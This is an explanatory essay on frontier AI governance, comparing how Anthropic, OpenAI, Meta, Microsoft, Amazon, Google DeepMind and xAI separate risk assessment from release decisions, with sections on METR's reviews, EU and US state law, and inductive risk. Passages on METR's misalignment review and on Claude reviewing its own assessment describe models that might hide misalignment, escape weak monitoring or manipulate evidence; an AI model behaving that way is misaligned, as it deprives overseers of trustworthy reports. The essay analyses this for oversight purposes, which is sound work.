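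Anthropic must arrange a full outside review, even if no one requests it, when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Redactions count as significant if they leave a reader of the public version unable to judge whether the company's conclusions are right. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each find the redactions significant, so the executives can't block that finding.

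In these full reviews, reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They may not have a financial interest in the company. They can publish anything but its confidential information, and may complain publicly about how Anthropic treated them. But they receive the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The outside review therefore comes later than the 1983 committee recommended. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews completed before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this, but the reviews would still come after the executives' decision.

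### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy did not let its executives use a model's benefits to justify inadequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy of September 2023 as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. If the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, it would pause. Executives still had to judge whether a model had reached that level and whether the safeguards were adequate.

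Those judgments became harder over time. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic stopped using tests specified in advance, which its board would have had to approve, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. By February 2026 the company was struggling to make this argument about AI research. Anthropic (2026) ruled that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but acknowledged that this required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

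Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats this as a substantial change. It also notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the original promise had effects well beyond Anthropic.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while less careful companies went ahead, they would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong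 argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both promises apply only when it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack that information.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the fundamental principle of the new design. Anthropic's argument explains why a company might not want to pause alone, but it doesn't answer this objection. People relied on the promise because it had no exception for competition. However, the promise was only ever as binding as the procedure for changing it. Under the current version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the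 board approves them after consulting the Trust.

The rewrite also changed what the executives decide. Under version 2, they mostly compared a model's abilities and safeguards with standards the company had already set. Now they judge whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and outsiders will find it harder to show that such a judgment is wrong.

### METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

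METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has published outside reviews of several parts of the Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

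By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It supported the new rating with eight main claims. Some are about what the models can do, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are about whether training has produced a misaligned model that nobody has detected, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it had.

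Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

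The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating stays reliable. If risk is low because a model is well trained and closely monitored, a more capable successor with the same training and monitoring might be safe too. But if it is low because the model isn't capable enough to do serious damage unnoticed, the rating could change with the next model. An executive who read only "low" in both assessments would miss this disagreement.

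METR gave its judgment about two months after Anthropic published the report, too late to influence the decision to approve it. The review was also fairly light. It relied only on the internal version of the report, and METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing from the company. This counts in Anthropic's favour, although a reviewer who knows the company can veto the review may still write more cautiously.

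The August report also includes a review of its misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A model may catch errors that people miss, but a misaligned one would have a reason to overlook some of them. Anthropic recognises a version of this problem in its policy, which recommends that, once AI can do much of the work behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether AI systems might have manipulated the evidence.

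### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

METR and Anthropic came closest to open disagreement over the threshold for automated AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

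Doubling the rate here means making two years of progress in one. The policy gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient:

- normal progress in one year: 3 × 3 = 9 times
- double the rate, so two normal years in one: 9 × 9 = 81 times

This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make progress twice as fast. In July, Anthropic revised the definition to make clear that AI must raise the overall pace of progress, not just offset a slowdown from other causes. The company had a sensible reason for this, since it wants to detect research that keeps speeding itself up. But the executives who would rule on the threshold proposed the change a few weeks before they published a report on whether their models had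 crossed it.

The public version of that report stated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Although the public wording wasn't false, it made an uncertain estimate close to the threshold look like a clear finding that Anthropic was below it.

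METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But the review found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which METR called an early warning.

On the same day, METR published a larger study of the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other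 developers' models. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

Anthropic decided how much of this the public could see. It could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a real safety concern for a company that wants AI progress to slow down, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Outsiders therefore know METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them.

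Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, describes other limits on METR's independence. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The policy's minimum rules for outside reviewers forbid financial interests and close personal relationships but do not mention job offers.

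Five days after METR's study, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. An earlier version had said only that it "may imminently" do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, whereas Anthropic judged that its expectations met a definition it had written. METR's figure of about two supports that judgment but couldn't have settled it, because the definition also depends on whether progress will keep accelerating.

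It isn't clear what the declaration requires Anthropic to do. For the automated research threshold, the policy lists plans such as ambitious security projects, close logging of AI development and outside review of Risk Reports, but not a halt. A separate rule requires a full outside review when a *model* has crossed the threshold. One day before the filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that this statement and the declaration can both be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the company's research as a whole. But together they allow Anthropic to say that it has met the threshold and that no model has yet triggered the mandatory review. If anyone disputes that reading, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for interpreting the policy under its own terms.

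### The training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay and that Anthropic "undertook it proactively".

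METR had judged the evidence about alignment inadequate in October, and the delay was meant partly to improve alignment. But Amodei did not describe the delay as a response to METR's judgment, and METR had agreed that the risk from the models it reviewed was low. Anthropic's policy didn't require a delay either. Since version 3.1, it has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if none of its commitments applies.

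The decision is evidence that executives who control both the assessment and the plan will sometimes choose caution even when it puts their company at a disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and its new shareholders had good reason to want the next model soon. But the same executives also decide when the delay ends. To check that decision, an outsider would need to know what standard of alignment and security the company had set and whether it had met it.

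In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. He also proposed laws that would take some of these decisions away from companies like his. Government agencies or organisations they license would test models, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies. The laws would also block the training or deployment of models that reached certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

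## Do other developers and the law require the two roles to be separate?

Neither the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor the three American state laws on frontier models require outright that one person assess the risk and another accept it. The EU code comes closest, because it gives companies a reason to keep the executive in charge of risk assessment out of research and product development. Among developers, Meta gives both jobs to the same two officers, Microsoft and Amazon divide them, and Google DeepMind and xAI describe the decision without making clear who makes it.

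### Five more frameworks

The table compares Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, and xAI's framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June. "Not stated" means that the passages on assessing and accepting risk do not mention the point.

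| Developer | Who assesses | Who decides | Must the decision-maker weigh benefits? | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff, with inside and outside experts as needed | "The appropriate governance function" | Only as one way to justify weaker security when releasing a model's weights | Not stated |
| Meta | Staff and experts run tests; the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level | The same two officers | Meta calls it important but sets no procedure | Oversees product and regulatory compliance |
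| Microsoft | Staff, with qualified outsiders where appropriate | Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Yes, the recommendation must argue that benefits outweigh residual risk | General oversight, alongside internal audit |
| Amazon | An evaluation team | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Meta has the least separation of the five. Its staff first test a model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director then rate its risk as critical, high, or moderate-or-lower, and that rating determines which safeguards the model needs. Once the safeguards are ready, one passage of the framework lets either officer approve the release, while a later passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, so a Director who disagreed would be objecting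 to a superior.

The same two officers confirm changes to the framework, which includes examples of the standards a model has to meet. One example covers tests of whether a model gives out information useful for biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals, so it could fail up to 60% of the tests with tricks and still pass. Publishing such figures is useful because outsiders can argue about whether 40% is enough. But the officers who confirm the standard also judge the evidence and approve the release.

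Before April, Meta's rule was to stop developing a critical model. Meta may now continue if safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so the officers have more to decide. Employees will be able to report violations anonymously, but Meta plans to send all reports to both officers and its internal governance function, and it mentions no exception for reports about either officer. Anthropic, by contrast, requires any complaint about its Responsible Scaling Officer to go to a board member.

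Meta partly separates assessment from development by keeping some of its safety tests from the teams that train its models, so those teams can't tune a model to pass them. This protects the test results, even though the same officers later use them both to assess risk and to weigh it against benefits.

Microsoft comes closest to requiring a risk-benefit decision. Its executives receive the test results with a recommendation, which must include arguments that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that customers can use it securely. Because all three conditions apply, large benefits can't make up for a high risk. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

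The executives must check that the recommendation and its supporting assessment were a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. This gives them a reason to question the assessors, as Ruckelshaus found he had to do at the EPA. Somebody on the assessors' side also has to write the case for release before the executives see it, a task that the 1983 committee would have called risk management. Microsoft doesn't specify whether that person also ran the tests.

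At Amazon, the team that tests for dangerous abilities must report any model that crosses a threshold to the senior vice president in charge of developing it, the Chief Security Officer and a company lawyer. Sending the report to all three makes it harder for the vice president to hide it. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision". Amazon doesn't explain whether senior leadership means those three people, or whether the testers work for the vice president whose model they are testing. If the testers do work for the vice president, the roles are separate but the testers have little protection from their boss.

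Google DeepMind writes that it releases a model externally only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. Its governance section is a single paragraph, in which the company promises that responsibilities are clearly defined throughout the organisation but doesn't list them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin. Google (2026) adds in its annual report on AI responsibility that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. A separate council on advanced AI includes senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. An outsider might guess that the Launch Review forum is the "governance function", but still wouldn't know who decides when its members disagree.

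Google DeepMind includes judgments about value and marginal risk in its conditions for finding a risk acceptable, rather than making them a separate decision. The company recommends a level of security for each dangerous ability, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, or if its security matches what other developers apply to similar models.

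xAI uses the term "risk owners", though for a different job. Its risk owners are responsible for reducing the risks the company has identified and for watching for serious incidents. They might therefore have to clean up after a release that they had no power to prevent. xAI describes the final decision to proceed as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", and does not identify in that passage who makes the judgment.

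### The three lines model

Meta refers to a "Lines of Defense" model, which comes from corporate risk management and is common in banking. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised it in 2020 and renamed it the Three Lines Model. The people who make and sell the product are the first line, and they are responsible for the risks they take. Specialists in the second line advise the first line, monitor it and challenge its decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report to the board so that management can't suppress their findings.

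Suppose a product team at an AI company wants to release a model. The head of the team is in the first line and is accountable for the risk. The safety evaluators are in the second line and might report that the safeguards are weak. Without repeating their tests, an internal auditor would check whether the evaluators had enough time and access, whether anyone changed their report, and whether the person who went ahead with the release despite the report recorded a reason.

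The argument for leaving the risk with the people who most want to launch is that they control the product and can make it safer, and that they might stop thinking about safety if another department took responsibility for the risk. The arrangement depends on the second line having enough standing to be heard. The Institute's 2020 version of the model allows companies to blend the first two lines, so it doesn't strictly require different people in each. It requires only that internal audit be independent of management.

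In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett described how AI companies could use the model. Research and product teams would form the first line, risk specialists would support and challenge them, and internal auditors would report to the board. Schuett expected this to expose risks that nobody was managing because each team thought another was, and to give directors a source of information other than the executives they oversee. He argued largely from other industries and had no trial at AI companies showing that the model worked.

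In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett focused on the third line. He argued that auditors could find safety practices that didn't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. A more accurate picture might have helped OpenAI's directors, who learned of the GPT-4 test in India by chance. Schuett also acknowledged that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors must be able to recognise bad practices. The last problem is serious in AI, where experts still disagree about what makes a good test of a dangerous model.

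The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic partly fit this model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does second-line work, though the chief executive appoints it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does both second-line work, overseeing the policy, and first-line work, approving releases.

### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares the frameworks of twelve developers, including the seven already discussed and smaller ones such as Cohere and G42. The paper scores each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gives the quotation and reasoning behind each score. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

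Of the four groups of criteria, the one that bears on roles is risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, and who checks. The median score in this group was 20%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 75%, a larger gap than in any other group.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score from copying the best of each peer |
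|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

SaferAI's researchers suggest that governance has the most room to improve because developers can borrow it from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risks are still being invented. This seems right, since developers can hire an internal auditor or write down who may veto a launch without a scientific breakthrough.

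Yet the SaferAI study found mechanisms for independent oversight "largely absent". Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Most developers also left it unclear who made the final decision or had a right of veto.

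These scores measure what companies have promised in one kind of document, and a company may do more than it promises there, or less. Google, for example, describes its Launch Review forum in its annual report but not in its safety framework. Microsoft did less than it promised when it skipped the required review of that GPT-4 test.

A high score can also mislead, because the researchers checked whether a commitment existed and did not grade its quality. Anthropic earned its 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose power to stop a release is uncertain. Assigning the scores also took judgment, and at least one of the researchers had helped write the proposal used as the benchmark. A developer that thinks aviation is a poor guide to AI could reject some of the criteria.

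Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have issued new versions of their frameworks in 2026, and Meta's now names its two decision-makers. But the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that updated frameworks sometimes still lacked independent audits and clear authority for decisions.

The scores are better evidence of which commitments outsiders can hold a company to. If a developer never promised that its evaluators would be independent of its product team, nobody can show that it broke such a promise. This matters more now that some governments can penalise a developer for departing from its own framework.

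### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the public or society. These developers can show they comply by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers these risks, and Meta refused to sign.

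Under the eighth commitment in that chapter, a signatory must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. The commitment divides the work into four responsibilities, which closely resemble the three lines with a board above them:

- Oversight means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk.
- Ownership means managing the risks and responding to serious incidents.
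- Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking on their work.
- Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the whole process is adequate.

A signatory may distribute these responsibilities to suit its structure, but the code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be good enough. In that arrangement, a board committee or similar independent body is responsible for oversight. The executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, own that risk. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring, including risk assessments. That executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that could produce the risk. Someone like a head of internal audit provides assurance.

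In this arrangement, the executive responsible for assessments cannot also be one of the executives who own the risk. An officer in Jared Kaplan's position, who helps direct Anthropic's research, probably could not hold the support and monitoring post, and neither could an executive at another company who ran both AI development and risk assessment.

The rule is still weaker than a requirement to separate assessors from decision-makers. A company can choose another structure and argue that it fulfils the commitment, and smaller companies get simpler terms. The code also allows someone other than the risk owner to decide whether to release a model. A chief executive who oversees both executives could send the assessment back and later approve the release, as at Anthropic. The risk owner's responsibilities also include the processes for assessing risk, so the two posts overlap more than their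 titles suggest.

Other parts of the code make such conduct easier to detect. Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The company must also generally have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Outsiders therefore do some of the assessment, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

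The code could become more demanding without anyone rewriting it. In an example framework based on the code and California's law, METR (2025) points out that signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. If most developers appointed a risk executive with no part in research, a regulator could more easily argue that a company without one had fallen behind the state of the art.

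The code has already influenced companies' wording. xAI takes much of its terminology from the code, including the phrase "systemic risk acceptance", and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section titled "Allocation of responsibility for risk management". But a company can easily adopt the code's headings, and doing so reveals little about who can overrule whom.

### California, New York and Illinois

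California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, regulates the decision mainly by requiring developers to explain it. In its framework, a large developer must describe, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it uses outside assessors, and what internal governance practices ensure that staff follow the framework. It must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards as part of deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. These requirements thus imply that the assessment should come before the decision, but the law does not specify who should do either.

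*SB 53* still gives assessors some protection. Its whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and forbid a developer to retaliate when they report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An evaluator who works for the executive planning the launch can therefore report a danger to someone else, though she has to be willing to accuse her employer.

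The state can fine developers for violating their own frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to keep its assessors separate from its decision-makers would, in principle, make the separation enforceable. However, the SaferAI study notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep the promise vague, as OpenAI did when it described the Safety Advisory Group's role in the framework it wrote to comply with the law.

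New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes, would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that stricter bill did not bar the designated person from both assessing and approving a model. Someone responsible for compliance also has a narrower duty than a risk owner, since they can ensure that the company files its reports on time without answering for the decision to release a model.

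Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), identifies *SB 315* as the first state law to do so. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. They will give companies without an internal audit function something like a third line, whose members don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

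An audit requirement makes the auditor independent of the company, but it doesn't separate the company's own assessors from its decision-makers. If auditors measure a developer against its own framework, they could conclude that Meta complied even though its two officers had rated a model's risk, judged its safeguards and approved its release.

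## Can assessors leave every value judgment to the decision-maker?

Assessors cannot leave every value judgment to the decision-maker. They can let the decision-maker choose how much risk to accept, but to produce an estimate they have to decide when the evidence is good enough, and that decision should depend partly on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

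### How sure is sure enough?

Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this judgment is partly ethical. For example, accepting that a drug is free of a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient takes much more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill someone. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

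Rudner set aside the more familiar complaint that scientists have biases, because critics could reply that a perfect scientist would overcome them. But even a perfectly detached scientist has to decide when to stop collecting evidence, and she can't decide that through detachment alone.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. This is the philosophical basis for separating assessors from decision-makers. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that tests suggest is free of live virus. A doctor might want to give it to a child and a vet to a pet monkey, and a level of confidence that justifies injecting the monkey may not justify injecting the child. A single verdict on the batch would serve one of them badly, so the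 scientist should give both the probability that it is free of live virus and let each decide whether that is high enough.

He also discussed whether to skate on a frozen lake. Suppose an expert puts the chance that the ice will hold at 80%. A skater who thinks a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good should go, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A skater who thinks a soaking is five times as bad should stay on the bank, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2. The expert can give both skaters the same estimate without knowing how bad either thinks a soaking would be.

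The argument works well when the expert can give a probability. Jeffrey acknowledged that the most influential statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning one. AI assessors frequently lack such grounds, which is one reason their reports contain words like "low" where Jeffrey would want a number.

Rudner had also anticipated the reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 80% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 80%, which raises the same question again. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he called the objection one of the weightiest against his view and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to it. His answer is logically decent, because someone can be 80% confident without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. But a team that has to publish a figure must decide when to stop checking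 it, and Rudner was right that the stakes affect that decision.

### Which figure should the assessors report?

The assessors at the invented company from the opening section put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year, within a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Suppose the chief executive has announced that the company will accept a risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. By setting that limit, the chief executive seems to have made the value judgment, leaving the assessors only to estimate the risk.

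| Figure the assessors report | Chance a year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 1 in 100,000 | Pass |
| Central estimate | 1 in 10,000 | Pass |
| Average, with 10% weight on each end | about 1 in 5,500 | Pass |
| Average, with 15% weight on each end | about 1 in 4,500 | Fail |
| Average, with equal weight on all three | about 1 in 2,700 | Fail |
| High end of the range | 1 in 1,000 | Fail |

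The central estimate is half the limit, and the high end is five times the limit. A rule about which figure to report therefore determines whether the company releases the model, even though the evidence and the limit stay the same.

Under Jeffrey's method the decision-maker needs a single probability, so the assessors average the three estimates, weighting each by how likely they think it is to be right. If they give 10% to each end and 80% to the middle, the average is 0.1 × 1/100,000 + 0.8 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 5,500, and the model passes. If they give 15% to each end, it fails. The assessors' evidence may not be good enough to tell 10% from 15%. An assessor who dreads a catastrophe will then lean towards 15%, and one who thinks needless delay leads to deaths will lean towards 10%, even though both are reporting their probabilities honestly.

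### Three readings of the same rat livers

The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that inductive risk arises when scientists choose methods and classify data, well before they finish the research and report the result, which is the stage Jeffrey pictured. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who dosed rats for two years and mounted samples of the rats' livers on slides. Pathologists classified the slides from the female rats for the original study, again for the EPA in 1980, and a third time for the paper industry in 1990, and they counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the last count used a new system meant to make the categories clearer, but they still disagreed and had to settle cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count.

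A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all malignant may lead industry to pay for unnecessary controls. Hiding the dose from her would help if doubtful slides were equally common at every dose, but most came from rats on the higher doses, whose livers also showed signs of poisoning she would recognise. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

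In Douglas's account, values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can never count as evidence. The best part of her argument is that regulators never see most of these choices. An official who receives a tumour rate can't reconsider how a pathologist read each slide. She is less convincing on who should weigh false positives against false negatives. Somebody must, but pathologists have no special authority to weigh public health against the interests of the paper industry.

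*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) adds that a party with money and connections can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make a reasonable, highly technical case for the result it prefers. The expert might sincerely ask for better data or propose a different method. An AI developer that disliked an estimate could likewise choose from several defensible methods.

### Can careful wording remove the problem?

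According to Stamenkovic (2024), philosophers of science have clearly shifted in recent decades towards giving values from outside science more influence at every stage of research. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended the older ideal. He thinks Douglas's scientists face a forced choice only because they assume they must give the regulator a single plain answer. They could instead report the tumour count under each classification, run several models, vary the significance level and present the whole range of results.

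Betz argues that scientists should weaken a claim if it is still uncertain. "The risk is 1 in 10,000" might become "we cannot exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000". They can keep hedging until the claim is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic, which officials accept without worrying about inductive risk. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidance to its authors, which recommends a full probability distribution only where knowledge is good enough, and vaguer statements where it isn't.

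Douglas answered in a 2009 book that a description of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and someone has to judge that the possible error is too small to matter. Betz replied that people could raise the same doubt about any fact, even that the earth is not flat, and that an admission of ignorance is usually well supported.

He is right about much of this. The invented company's assessors could give the chief executive the whole table. She would see that the verdict depends on how much weight the high estimate deserves, and could take responsibility for choosing.

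But hedging has drawbacks that Betz passes over too quickly. A claim can be safe from error and also useless. "It is possible that this model could help someone build a weapon" is true of many models, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The number of alternatives also grows fast. Ten yes-or-no choices in an assessment produce 1,024 versions of the estimate, and somebody has to pick the few that an executive will read. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele argues that advisers can't avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. If a company's scale offers only "low", "medium" and "high", an assessor whose view falls between two of them has to round it, and so has a reason to consider which mistake would be worse.

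### Judgments inside AI verdicts

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group needs a view on how much risk is tolerable and how sure it should be before it can find that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's framework sets no number for either, so two members could agree on every estimate and still reach different verdicts. The group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, so its verdict may already include a view about marginal risk when the chief executive receives it.

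The group has somewhat less freedom on capability thresholds because staff set the indicative test scores beforehand, but its decision still reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI wants tests that seldom raise false alarms (high precision) and seldom miss a dangerous model (high recall). For any given test, moving the pass mark to reduce one of these errors increases the other, as in studies of rats.

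Anyone deciding how much to trust a worrying test score has to weigh the harm of a missed danger against the harm of a false alarm. A missed danger could kill thousands of people. A false alarm at the Critical level can delay a useful model, and safeguards also use computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

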